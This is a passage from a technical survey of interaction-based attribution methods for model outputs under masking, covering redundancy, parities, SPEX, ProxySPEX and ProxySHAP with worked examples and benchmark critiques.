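| 4 | 0.27 | 0.67 | −2 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.48 | −5 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Refitting eliminates the absurd predictions for the full set, but it moves much of the error to the mask that removes every copy. With five copies, the surrogate predicts an output of 0.50 when all are removed. Only one mask in 32 removes all five, so least squares gives that case little weight, even though only that case shows whether the model needs the information.

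Adding pair terms doesn't improve the predicted loss from removing all the copies at once. With k copies, the linear and second-order surrogates both predict a loss of 2k/2ᵏ, which is 0.50 for four copies and 0.31 for five, while the true loss is 1. The mask that keeps every copy and the mask that removes every copy are complements, so the pair terms cancel in the difference between the two predictions, as they do in paired sampling.

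Adding pairwise terms can make the prediction for a single deletion worse. With four copies, the second-order surrogate predicts 0.81 for the full set and 1.06 after one copy is deleted, a gain of 0.25 when the true output does not change. The linear surrogate predicts a loss of 0.13, which is closer despite its much lower R².

Redundancy among many parts is also easy to overlook, because it causes little variation under random masks. With ten copies, the R² limits fall to 0.01 and 0.05, but only one mask in 1,024 removes all ten, so the average squared error is about 0.001. If the rest of the prompt makes the output vary much more than that, missing the redundancy hardly lowers the overall R². A high R² on half-masked prompts is therefore no evidence that a model has only one source for a fact.

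As with two parts, a lower keep rate makes redundancy easier to detect but ANDs harder to detect. At a keep rate of 0.1, about a third of the masks remove all ten copies, and the limits rise to 0.59 for the linear surrogate and 0.89 for the second-order one.

### Grouping the copies

The simplest remedy is to treat the copies as one part, which each mask keeps or removes as a whole. A linear surrogate can then represent the OR exactly, with a single score of 1. Grouping also reduces the number of parts, so fitting all the other terms takes less compute.

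This works only if someone knows the groups before running the masks and the members of each group are interchangeable for the output in question. Two passages that give the same date of birth are interchangeable for a question about the date, but not for a question about the place of birth if only one of them mentions it. The surrogate can't reveal a wrong grouping, since no mask separates the members, but a few extra masks that keep one member at a time would.

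Negative pair scores from an earlier fit can suggest which parts to group. They work best for small groups, because each pair's Fourier coefficient halves with every additional copy. With ten copies it is about −0.001, far below the sampling error at 10,000 masks.

### Adding OR terms

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, keep the parts separate and add a second type of term, the OR term. An OR term for a set T contributes its weight whenever the mask keeps at least one member of T. In their example, "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective is enough to make the review negative, so the effect disappears only when a mask removes both.

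OR terms alone can reproduce any value function, just as AND terms can. The weight of a non-empty set S is

b(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(all parts except T), over all sets T contained in S

For a single part, the OR coefficient is the output on the full input minus the output with that part deleted. The Möbius (AND) coefficient is the effect of adding the part to an empty input. An OR of k parts needs one OR term but 2ᵏ − 1 AND terms, and for an AND of k parts the numbers are reversed.

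Models presumably contain both kinds of dependence, so Li and Zhang split the output v between them. For each mask, they assign v/2 + γ to the AND terms and v/2 − γ to the OR terms, where γ can be any number and may differ between masks. Every choice of γ reproduces the outputs exactly. They choose the values that minimize the sum of the terms' absolute weights, which favors a description with few terms. To shorten it further, they allow an error on each mask of up to 5 per cent of the difference between the outputs on the full and fully masked inputs.

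OR terms help a second-order surrogate only if they contain at least three parts, because an OR of two parts equals m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂, which the surrogate can already represent. They can also shorten mixtures of AND and OR. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) consider a question that a model answers correctly if its training data include at least one source from each of several sets of alternatives. Their low-rank surrogates store this pattern compactly. With two sets of two sources, the AND expansion has nine terms and goes up to order four. Three OR terms are enough, one for each set and one, with a negative weight, for all four sources.

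At a keep rate of one half, the best second-order surrogate for this function has an R² of 0.92, compared with 0.67 for the function with four interchangeable parts. Both functions have fourth-order terms, so the highest order among a function's terms is a poor guide to how much a low-order surrogate misses.

The remedy assumes that a short list of AND and OR terms exists. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) puts the number of terms above a threshold τ on the order of n^κ/τ, where n is the number of parts and κ was between 0.9 and 1.2 in its experiments. The list therefore grows roughly in proportion to n. For language models, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* reports that the largest 3 to 5 per cent of the terms reproduce the outputs on all masks with minimal error. For a question with 13 maskable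 words, 3 per cent is about 490 terms for 8,192 outputs. This compresses the outputs well, but it doesn't test prediction, because the procedure uses every output before choosing the terms.

The procedure needs all 2ⁿ outputs, so it is limited to short inputs. For longer inputs, researchers could add OR columns to an ordinary regression on sampled masks, but each order has as many possible OR terms as AND terms. At a keep rate of one half, an OR column for five parts is 0 in only one mask in 32, so its weight depends on a small portion of the data.

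### Why a parity leaves no lower-order trace

A k-way parity is a single Fourier term of order k, so at a keep rate of one half no lower-order surrogate can have an R² above zero, however many masks it is fitted to.

Suppose we know whether a mask keeps each member of a parity except one. That member is equally likely to be present or missing, and its presence flips the output, so the average output is the same whichever other members are present. For example, in a parity of three with outputs of +1 and −1, the discrete derivative of any pair is +4 when the third member is present and −4 when it is missing. The pair score is the average of the two, which is zero.

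Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that when the output is an XOR of several parts, a guess that contains all but one of them is no more correlated with the output than a guess that contains none. A method that builds up the set gradually therefore gets no sign that it is close.

A parity has low-order Möbius coefficients, but they don't help. Truncating the expansion of a four-way parity after the pairwise terms predicts 17 for the full set, where the true output is 1.

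If the output depends only on the parity, the failure is obvious, because the output varies a great deal and the surrogate explains none of the variation. In a real prompt, a parity is more likely to be one influence among many, and a low-order surrogate cannot distinguish the variation it causes from random noise.

### Parities at other keep rates

The cancellation requires each member to be present exactly half the time. At a keep rate p, let μ = 2p − 1. Each member of the parity then has a covariance of μ^(k−1)(1 − μ²) with the output, if every xᵢ is +1 for a kept part and −1 for a missing one. Parts outside the parity have a covariance of zero. The best linear surrogate has

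R² = k μ^(2k−2) (1 − μ²) / (1 − μ^(2k))

| Parts in the parity | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0 | below 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0 | below 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.63 |

At a keep rate of 0.9, about 95 per cent of the masks remove at most one member of a four-way parity. In these masks, the output flips only when a member is missing, which looks like an ordinary effect of single parts. A keep rate of 0.1 works equally well, because the formula depends only on the distance from one half.

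Suppose a prompt has 100 parts and the output is the parity of four of them. At a keep rate of 0.9, each of the four has a correlation of about 0.34 with the output. With 1,000 masks, chance correlations for the other 96 parts rarely exceed 0.1, so the four are easy to pick out. A regression on all 16 combinations of these four parts then recovers the parity. At a keep rate of 0.6, the correlation is only 0.008, and finding the four parts this way would take hundreds of thousands of masks.

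Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, recommend a keep rate of about 1 − 1/k. The work needed to find the members then grows linearly with the number of parts and only polynomially with k, even if some outputs are wrong. At a fixed keep rate, it grows exponentially with k.

Knowing the members of a parity does not guarantee accurate predictions on half-masked inputs. Cornacchia and Mossel trained ordinary neural networks on strongly biased inputs. The networks fitted their training data perfectly but still made errors on uniform inputs, because training had almost never included inputs with about half of the bits set to 1. Training on biased inputs first and then switching to uniform ones solved this problem. A related paper, *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023), used this order for parities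 over 100 inputs and reports that 100,000 samples were enough for every parity it tried. For functions with several parity terms, the method mostly helped with the lowest-order term.

Cornacchia and Mossel also construct functions for which biased inputs are misleading. The output is the parity of one set of parts if the input keeps few parts, and the parity of a different set if it keeps many. Masks at a keep rate of 0.9 would then identify parts that don't affect the output when half the input is masked. A language model could plausibly show a milder version of this, since a prompt missing a tenth of its words is still readable, but one missing half often isn't.

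### Searching for a parity with random masks

At a keep rate of one half, the difficulty is mostly the computation needed to find the right set of parts, since few masks are needed to identify it. There are about 75 million sets of five among 100 parts. If the output is a pure parity of one of these sets, each random mask rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so 35 masks are nearly always enough to leave only the right one. Barak and colleagues give the general requirement as about k log n masks for a parity of k parts among n.

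Without noise, each output shows whether an odd or even number of the parity's members is missing. This is a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so about n masks give enough equations to find all the members at once by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear systems. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), which uses parities as a test case for learning from worked steps, adds noise because the problem would otherwise be easy.

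Gaussian elimination fails if some of the equations are wrong. One can repeat it on different batches of masks until one batch has no errors. If one output in ten is wrong, this takes about 38,000 attempts on average with 100 parts, which is feasible, but more than 10⁴⁵ with 1,000 parts. A parity inside a language model's output is likely to be even noisier, because the effects of all the other words act as noise.

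The obvious alternative is to test every set of k parts, but the number of sets grows like n^k. Barak and colleagues report that learning noisy parities is widely believed to take n^Ω(k) steps, even when the noise is very small. Nobody has proved this for all algorithms, but several cryptographic schemes depend on it. It has been proved for methods that use the data only through approximate averages of the output times some function of the input. These include least squares and the lasso, which use the outputs only through the average product of the output and each column.

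Some algorithms are faster than enumeration, but they improve the exponent by only a constant factor. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* (Chen, Shu and Zhou, 2024) gives the best known running time as about (n/k)^(0.8k) when a fixed share of the outputs is wrong, compared with about (n/k)^k for enumeration. The paper's algorithm takes about (ηn/k)^k steps, where η is the share of wrong outputs, so it helps most when errors are rare.

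Brute-force search is more feasible than these formulas suggest when the input has a moderate number of parts. Suppose that a parity of five among 100 parts accounts for a tenth of the output's variance. Its Fourier coefficient is then about 0.32 standard deviations of the output. With 1,000 masks, the largest coefficient expected by chance among the 75 million possible sets of five is about 0.19, so the true set stands out. Checking every set takes about 75 billion simple operations, or minutes on an ordinary computer. With 1,000 parts, the same search would take about 110,000 times as long.

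The difficulty also depends on the masks being random. Researchers who can choose the masks can start from any one and switch one part at a time, and each switch that flips the output identifies a member of the XOR. Designed sets of masks can identify the members with fewer tests.

### Parity in trained models

Negation is the most likely source of XOR-like dependence in language, but real sentences rarely produce a pure XOR. "Her acting never fails to impress" would be a pure XOR of "never" and "fails" only if the model gave the same score with both words as with neither, and the same score with either word alone. In the invented outputs for this example, the single words account for about a third of the variance. Three negations in one sentence could produce a third-order parity, but few people write such sentences.

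The best evidence on real models comes from Butler and colleagues, who examined 20 inputs from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. They listed the largest Fourier terms for each input and found that, on average, more than 80 per cent of the sets formed by removing one part from a listed term were also on the list. For a pure parity of four parts, the figure would be zero, because its triples have no weight. They found the terms with SPEX, which can find a high-order term without first finding its subsets, so the result isn't just a product of the search.

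The average may make pure parities look rarer than they are. Single-part terms pass the test almost automatically, because removing their only part leaves the empty set, whose coefficient is the mean output and is nearly always large. If half of the listed terms were single parts and all of them passed, an average of 80 per cent would mean that only 60 per cent of the larger terms passed. The surrogates also left up to a tenth of the variance unexplained.

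Kang and colleagues found a high-order interaction with visible lower-order effects. They gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, and the model answered incorrectly 92 per cent of the time. SPEX found a negative fourth-order interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". The two occurrences of "trolley" also had the most negative SHAP scores of all words, so half of the set could be found from individual scores.

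One example suggests that terms containing a negation may be less stable than others when the prompt template changes. For the question "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs?", *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* found a term for "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" with a weight of 0.52. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template reduced that weight to −0.06, while the weight of the term for "lay" and "eggs" barely changed.

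In theory, large parities should also be rare, because networks have trouble learning them. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of networks on parities of k bits among n, with k from two to four and n up to 30. The networks succeeded, but the number of training steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. Most of the networks showed no visible progress for a long time before their error suddenly dropped. Ordinary training on final answers is therefore unlikely to produce a parity of many parts unless the data also contain lower-order clues.

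Worked steps remove this obstacle. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* gives a simple algorithm that finds which variables a noisy parity depends on in polynomial time if the training examples show the running result after each step. A model trained on written-out reasoning could thus learn to track whether a count is odd or even over a long list. A low-order surrogate is most likely to miss a real parity on prompts that require this kind of tracking.

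## Can the important interactions be found without listing them all?

The important interactions can be found without listing them all if only a few matter, or if the sets with large coefficients contain smaller sets whose coefficients are also large. Least squares and the lasso need one column for every candidate set, or 79 million columns for interactions up to order five among 100 parts. SPEX avoids building these columns because it uses masks chosen so that a short calculation identifies the sets with large coefficients. Two later methods fit decision trees to randomly masked inputs and extract the interactions from the trees.

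### Sparsity and hierarchy

Sparsity means that nearly all Fourier coefficients are close to zero. A 400-word review has about 10¹²⁰ possible coefficients, and Kang and colleagues report that their surrogates use only about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent of the possible coefficients. This percentage is less impressive than it looks, because any list that fits in a computer would be a tiny share of the total.

The number of terms needed for good predictions is more informative. Butler and colleagues kept only the largest coefficients in their fitted surrogates and found that about 200 predicted the outputs as well as the full list. This held for movie reviews of 256 to 512 words, where 200 terms is fewer than one per word, and for captioned images with 60 to 85 parts. The test can't rule out that the full surrogate had already missed many tiny coefficients.

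Hierarchy means that if a set of many parts has a large coefficient, some of its subsets do too. Butler and colleagues measure this with the direct subset rate. They list the k sets with the largest coefficients. For each set on the list, they calculate what share of the subsets formed by removing exactly one part are also on the list. The rate is the average of these shares.

Their example is a list of four sets: the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The empty set counts as 1 by convention. The sets {1} and {2} also count as 1, because removing their only part leaves the empty set, which is on the list. The set {1, 3} counts as 1/2, because removing 3 leaves {1}, which is on the list, but removing 1 leaves {3}, which isn't. The rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4 = 7/8.

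On the 20 sentiment and image-captioning inputs discussed earlier, the direct subset rate was above 80 per cent for every list length tested. Single parts inflate this figure, but two other measures provide more information.

The staircase rate is the share of listed sets that can be built up one part at a time, in some order, without leaving the list. It was nearly 100 per cent. The strong hierarchy rate is the share of listed sets whose subsets are all on the list. It was lower and fell as the list grew. In the four-set example, the staircase rate is 100 per cent, because {1, 3} can be reached through {1}, and the strong hierarchy rate is 75 per cent. So large interactions in these inputs usually had at least one chain of large subsets leading up to them, but their subsets were not always all large. Both tasks mask inputs, so hierarchy remains an assumption for attention heads and training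 examples.

### SPEX: folding coefficients together

SPEX requires sparsity but not hierarchy. It adapts a sparse Fourier algorithm from 2014. The unmodified algorithm failed on every problem Kang and colleagues tried.

The masks come from a small number of switches, b in all. Each switch controls a random half of the parts, and a part is kept if an odd number of its switches are on. With b switches there are 2ᵇ settings, and each setting gives one mask. The parity term of any set of parts then depends only on the switches, so many sets have identical parity terms on these masks. The transform of the 2ᵇ outputs therefore gives 2ᵇ numbers, or bins, and each bin contains the sum of the coefficients of all the sets that look alike:

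U(j) = Σ F(T), over all sets T that fall into bin j

When the coefficients of different sets are added together in one bin, Kang and colleagues call this aliasing. With 100 parts and eight switches, each of the 256 bins contains the sum of 2⁹² coefficients. The sum is still useful if at most one of them is large, which is likely because few sets have large coefficients.

The sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" is short enough to work through by hand. Suppose switch A controls "Her", "acting", "never" and "impress", and switch B controls "acting", "fails", "to" and "impress". The outputs are the same invented ones as before and depend only on "never" and "fails".

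| Switches on | Words kept | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 |
| A | Her, acting, never, impress | 0 |
| B | acting, fails, to, impress | −1 |
| A and B | Her, never, fails, to | 4 |

Each bin is the average of the four outputs after flipping the sign of any output for which an odd number of the bin's switches are on. The bin for A and B is (1 − 0 + 1 + 4)/4 = 1.5. The other three bins are 1 for no switches, −1 for A and −0.5 for B. These are the coefficients from the full expansion, except that Kang and colleagues' convention reverses the signs for the single parts.

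But the bin of A and B contains 16 different sets, and the value 1.5 could belong to any of them. The sets include "never" with "fails", "acting" alone, "impress" alone, and "Her" with "to".

### Shifts show which set is in a bin

SPEX finds the right set by running the same masks again with a fixed group of parts flipped, so that kept parts are removed and removed parts are kept. Flipping a group P changes the sign of a set's coefficient if P contains an odd number of the set's members, and otherwise leaves it alone:

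U_P(j) = Σ (−1)^|T∩P| F(T), over the same sets T

Each such shift therefore gives one yes-or-no fact about the set that dominates the bin. In the example, five shifts are enough. Each one flips "impress" and the word named at the top of its column.

| Bin | No shift | Her | acting | never | fails | to | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Empty set |
| A | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | never |
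| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | fails |
| A and B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | never, fails |

Flipping either "never" or "fails" changes the sign of the last bin, but the other three shifts do not. Among sets of at most two words, only the pair "never" and "fails" has this pattern. "Acting" alone would change sign only in its own column, and "impress" alone would do so in all five.

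The example uses 24 of the 64 possible masks. A second-order regression on six words has only 22 terms, so the method doesn't reduce the number of masks needed at this size. The example also has no protection against errors. If noise hid the sign change for "fails", the pattern in the last row would match "never" alone. SPEX would catch this particular mistake, because it checks that the decoded set belongs to the bin, and "never" belongs to bin A.

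### An error-correcting code

For long inputs, SPEX takes its shifts from a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code from digital communications. Such a code adds check bits to a message so that a receiver can correct a limited number of wrong bits. Here the message is an n-bit string marking the members of the set, and the sign changes under the shifts are its check bits.

The decoder receives only the check bits. SPEX fills in the message with zeros, so each member of the set looks like one wrong bit. If the code can repair t wrong bits, decoding succeeds whenever

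(members of the set) + (wrong signs) ≤ t

The Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, an algebraic procedure, then finds the set without trying candidates. Kang and colleagues use t = 5, so a pair can be decoded even if up to three signs are wrong, but a set of five can be decoded only if every sign is right.

Wrong signs come from the other coefficients in the bin. Suppose a set accounts for 1 per cent of the output's variance and the rest is spread evenly over 256 bins. The set's coefficient is then 0.1 standard deviations of the output, and the other coefficients in its bin typically add up to about 0.06. Each sign is wrong about 5 per cent of the time. With 100 parts and 40 shifts, a pair would be decoded about 80 per cent of the time and a set of five parts about 10 per cent of the time. A set that accounted for 10 per cent of the output's variance would almost never have a wrong sign. SPEX improves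 these odds with soft decoding, which treats values close to zero as uncertain and tries several of the most likely sign patterns.

### Collisions and message passing

Two large coefficients sometimes fall into the same bin. SPEX therefore repeats the procedure with three independent sets of switches, because coefficients that share a bin under one set will probably fall into different bins under another.

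Suppose a second arrangement puts "never" and "fails" on the same switch. Their coefficients then share a bin and sum to −1.5. Flipping "never" changes the sum to 0.5, and flipping "fails" changes it to −0.5. A single coefficient would change sign but not size, so the bin must hold more than one. The first arrangement already gave −1 as the coefficient for "never". Subtracting that coefficient, with its sign changes, leaves −0.5 for every shift except "fails" and 0.5 for "fails", which is the pattern "fails" would produce alone.

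SPEX decodes whatever sets it can, estimates each coefficient as the average of its bin values with the sign changes undone, and subtracts the estimate from the matching bins in all three arrangements. It repeats these steps until it can decode no more sets. Kang and colleagues call this process message passing. The surrogate is the sum of the parity terms found.

The total number of masks is about

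3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log₂ n

for three arrangements, eight switches and t = 5. This comes to about 25,500 masks for 100 parts and 38,300 for 1,000. (Butler and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for 100 parts.) The number of sets of up to five parts grows from 79 million to over 8 trillion between those two sizes. The masks don't depend on earlier outputs, so they can all run in parallel. Still, 25,500 masks are a lot for a large model. At the 1.7 seconds per mask that Butler and colleagues needed for attention heads, they would take about 12 hours.

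SPEX isn't necessary for short inputs and low orders. Kang and colleagues point out that a lasso on all parity terms is feasible in these cases, and they found that it usually predicts better than a lasso on AND terms. They suggest that a refined SPEX would choose between the parity lasso and its current method depending on n and the maximum order.

### Chosen masks and random masks

Nearly every SPEX mask would look random on its own, with each part kept half the time, but SPEX relies on the masks coming in groups that differ by flipping a known set of parts. A random sample of 25,000 masks of a 100-part prompt would almost never contain two masks that differ in exactly a chosen set of parts.

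This makes a large difference for parities. With random masks at a keep rate of one half, a parity of five parts produces no lower-order effects, and the known methods for noisy outputs need a search that grows steeply with the number of parts. With SPEX, the parity is one coefficient in one bin, and the shifts identify its parts directly. Finding it takes no more masks than finding a pair, though SPEX can tolerate fewer wrong signs.

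The disadvantage is that SPEX can't use masks that someone else has already run. For example, it can't use the 300,000 networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, because their training sets don't differ by the required flips. A user also can't stop early with a few thousand masks and expect a rough answer. Butler and colleagues found that SPEX needed many masks to be competitive with a lasso on single parts.

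### ProxySPEX: fitting trees to random masks

ProxySPEX exploits hierarchy to use fewer masks. It draws random masks at a keep rate of one half and fits boosted decision trees, which serve as the proxy, to the outputs. A decision tree splits the masks by whether one part is present, splits each resulting group by another part, and so on, then predicts a single value for each final group, called a leaf. Boosting fits hundreds of such trees in sequence, each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their predictions.

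A path through three splits can represent an interaction of three parts, so trees include high-order terms without a column for each. At each step, the fitting procedure chooses the single split that reduces the error most. It therefore finds a triple easily if one member has an effect alone, a second has an effect given the first, and the third has an effect given both. The staircase rate measures this, and Butler and colleagues cite a proof that decision trees learn functions of this form. Random forests did worse in their tests. A forest averages trees that are each fitted to the whole function, whereas boosting can use different trees for different terms of a sum.

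The next step converts the trees into Fourier coefficients. A leaf has only a constant. At a split on part i, let L(S) and R(S) be the coefficients of the branches where i is missing and present. The coefficients of the combined tree are

F(S) = (L(S) + R(S))/2

F(S with i added) = (L(S) − R(S))/2

Take a tree for "never" and "fails" that splits on "never" first. Without "never", the two leaves are 1 without "fails" and −1 with it. This branch has a constant of (1 − 1)/2 = 0 and a coefficient of (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for "fails". With "never", the leaves are 0 and 4, which give a constant of 2 and a coefficient of −2. Combining the two branches gives

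- (0 + 2)/2 = 1 for the constant
- (0 − 2)/2 = −1 for "never"
- (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5 for "fails"
- (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 for the pair

These are the same four coefficients that SPEX decoded from its bins. Coefficients from different trees add together. A tree with d levels can have up to 4ᵈ coefficients, so ProxySPEX keeps only the largest.

It can then refit those coefficients by regression on the original masks. Butler and colleagues do this only if it lowers the cross-validation error, which is the error on masks left out of the fit. Refitting 200 terms on 5,000 masks adds only about 4 per cent to the unexplained variance, according to the earlier formula for least squares. The actual increase is somewhat larger, because the same masks also determined which 200 terms to keep.

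Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masks in their experiments, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 parts. They report that ProxySPEX matches the R² of SPEX with about a tenth of the masks. Fitting the trees takes time, so ProxySPEX was only about three times faster than SPEX overall for a small text classifier and five times faster for a larger model of images and captions. Because the masks are random, they could also apply the method to the CIFAR-10 networks from Ilyas and colleagues.

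A short list of terms also makes searching for the best mask practical. Butler and colleagues use one to find the ten parts whose removal would change the predicted output most. They convert the list to AND terms and give each term a variable that is 1 only if all its parts are present. The predicted output is then a weighted sum of these variables, which standard integer programming software can maximize. They also use this procedure to choose which attention heads to keep.

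### ProxySHAP: exact scores from the trees

One can compute any interaction index from the surrogate that ProxySPEX produces. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which skips the Fourier coefficients and computes the index directly from the trees. An optional step then corrects for the difference between the trees and the model.

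The direct computation works because every leaf is a simple function. A mask reaches a leaf with value c if it keeps all the parts in one set, R, and removes all the parts in another set, L. The leaf affects the score of a set S only if every member of S is in R or L. Its contributions are

Banzhaf interaction: c · (−1)^u / 2^(|L|+|R|−|S|)

Shapley interaction: c · (−1)^u / [(a + b + 1) · C(a + b, a)]

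where u is the number of members of S in L, and a and b are the numbers of other parts in R and L.

For the pair "never" and "fails", the path has no other parts, so every leaf has a weight of +1 or −1. Both formulas give the discrete derivative, 4 − 0 − (−1) + 1 = 6. For "never" alone, every leaf has a weight of +½ or −½, and the sum is its Shapley value, (4 + 0 + 1 − 1)/2 = 2.

The time for one score grows with the number of nodes in the trees rather than with 4ᵈ. In tests on nine datasets, this method was 2 to more than 10,000 times faster than computing the scores through Fourier coefficients, except for third-order scores from trees with three levels, where the Fourier method was sometimes slightly faster. Similar formulas exist for Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf.

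### When to correct the trees' errors

Exact scores for the trees are not exact scores for the model, because the trees don't fit the model perfectly. Interaction indices are linear, so the missing piece is the score of the residual:

score of v = score of the trees + score of (v − trees)

Thies and colleagues estimate the second term with the averages from SHAP-IQ. These averages are less noisy on the residual than on the raw output, because the residual varies less. With all 2ⁿ masks, the corrected scores would be exact even if the scores from the trees alone were still wrong.

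With fewer masks, the correction removes bias but adds sampling error. For Shapley interactions, if all mask sizes are equally likely, Thies and colleagues prove that the variance of the average for a set of s parts is at most of the order of

B² · n^(s−1) / M

where M is the number of masks, s is at least 2, and B is the largest absolute value of the function being averaged. For single parts, log n replaces the power of n. With 100 parts and 10,000 masks, n^(s−1)/M is 0.01 for pairs but 1 for triples. The error of a triple's correction could then be as large as the largest residual, which would swamp most triple scores.

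The theorem assumes the function is fixed before the masks are drawn. ProxySHAP breaks this assumption because it uses the same masks to fit the trees and to estimate the residual's scores. Thies and colleagues tried separate masks for the two steps but got worse results, presumably because each step then had fewer masks.

They tested the correction on 32 tabular datasets, and it reliably improved Shapley values. It also improved scores for pairs on datasets with up to 90 features if there were enough masks, but it made scores for triples worse at more than 30 features, even with many masks. They recommend using it with fewer than 30 parts, or when M is much larger than n^(k−1) for interactions up to order k.

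The second condition seems too lenient for triples. With 36 parts, n² is about 1,300 and 35,000 masks is 27 times that, yet datasets of this size are in the range where the correction did harm. The theory also predicts poorly when the correction helps for Banzhaf interactions. Their variance bound grows only with √n, but at 35,000 masks the correction for pairs stopped helping at about 35 features, far fewer than for Shapley interactions. The bound also quadruples with each part added to the set, which matters more than n at these sizes.

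### ProxySHAP's benchmarks

Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with ProxySPEX, KernelSHAP-IQ, SHAP-IQ and two other sampling methods on 54 datasets with 12 to 1,776 parts. They explained 30 inputs per dataset and measured the squared error of the interaction scores, divided by the sum of the squared true scores. ProxySHAP generally had the lowest error for both small and large numbers of masks, often by several orders of magnitude.

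However, KernelSHAP-IQ was better than the trees for pairwise Shapley interactions on some datasets with 33 to 36 features when it had many masks. A regression with explicit pair terms also sometimes beat the trees, for example on pairwise Banzhaf scores for the crime data, which have 101 features. The default was 100 trees with up to six levels, but 2,000 trees with three levels were clearly better on datasets with more than 1,000 features.

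The benchmark favors ProxySHAP. On all 24 tabular datasets with more than 25 features, the model to be explained was a set of boosted trees, which Thies and colleagues acknowledge may help a tree proxy. They report that its advantage persists for other kinds of models, but most of those had at most 25 parts. The larger ones with known scores were a graph network with up to 35 parts and synthetic sums of AND terms with 70 and 90 parts, and AND terms are perfectly hierarchical.

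Second, the ProxySPEX baseline used the same default trees as ProxySHAP, which isolates the effect of the extraction method, but Butler and colleagues tuned their trees for each input. The baseline also kept only enough Fourier coefficients to cover 95 per cent of the energy. When Thies and colleagues raised this cutoff, the ProxySPEX scores moved closer to those of ProxySHAP. Much of the gap therefore comes from discarding small coefficients, which matter more for accurate interaction scores than for predicting outputs.

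A test on CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a caption, avoids the first problem because CLIP is a neural network. The second problem remains because ProxySPEX again used the default trees. Thies and colleagues explained 200 image–caption pairs with about 60 to 72 parts each, using second-order Faith-Banzhaf scores. True scores are not available at this size, so they added or deleted parts in order of estimated importance and measured how quickly the output rose or fell. For the same computing time, ProxySHAP without the correction gave better results than either ProxySPEX or the regression from earlier work on CLIP. The correction made ProxySHAP about ten times slower and didn't improve the scores.

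### Functions that defeat the search

Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the interactions aren't sparse. The number of bins gives a rough limit. If 200 large coefficients fall at random into 256 bins, each has a 46 per cent chance of being alone in a given arrangement and an 84 per cent chance in at least one of the three. Message passing can usually separate most of the rest. With 1,000 large coefficients, the chance of being alone in at least one arrangement is only 6 per cent, so decoding can barely start. Adding switches would help, but each one doubles the number of masks.

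Tree proxies have a different weakness. They can do poorly when no single part has any average effect, because the first split is then a guess. Butler and colleagues demonstrated this with two synthetic functions, each built from ten random sets of five parts. In the first function, the sets and all their subsets had random coefficients, and boosted trees predicted it far better than a lasso, a random forest or a neural network. In the second, only the ten sets themselves had coefficients, so no single part had an average effect, and the trees did poorly even though the function was much sparser.

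The table compares the two approaches on four functions of 100 parts. It assumes a keep rate of one half, the usual settings for SPEX, and about 5,000 masks for the trees.

| Function | Non-zero coefficients, without the constant | SPEX | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of five parts | 31 | They usually fall into separate bins | Every member has a visible effect |
| Parity of five parts | 1 | The shifts identify it directly | No first split reduces the error |
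| Any one of ten copies is enough | 1,023 | At least four share every bin, and 386 have more than five members | Only about five masks remove all the copies |
| All 4,950 pairs, equally weak | 4,950 | About 19 share each bin | Each coefficient is about as large as its sampling error |

Both approaches fail when many parts are redundant, but the second has a suitable form and fails for lack of data. A tree can represent ten interchangeable copies with a single path of ten splits, and masks with a lower keep rate would provide more examples in which all the copies are removed. Neither approach suits the dense pairs, for which an unpenalised regression on all pairs would do better, given enough masks.

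Some of these failures show up as a low held-out R². Butler and colleagues caution that if the trees predict the outputs badly, the interactions read off them may not reflect the model's behavior. But the list can be incomplete even when R² is high. If a parity accounts for 3 per cent of the variance and hierarchical terms for the rest, a tree proxy could reach an R² of 0.97 without finding the parity.

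## Could a measured interaction come from the masking, the output scale or noise?

Masking, the output scale and noise can all produce interaction terms, and a more careful interaction index doesn't solve the problem. Gevaert and Saeys describe three choices that determine any removal-based explanation: the model behavior to explain, the way of removing parts, and the weights that turn the outputs into scores. The first two fix the value function v before an index is chosen, so whatever they introduce into v carries over to every index.

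### The scale of the output

Suppose that a correct answer has probability P and that its log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), are

−1 + 2m₁ + 2m₂

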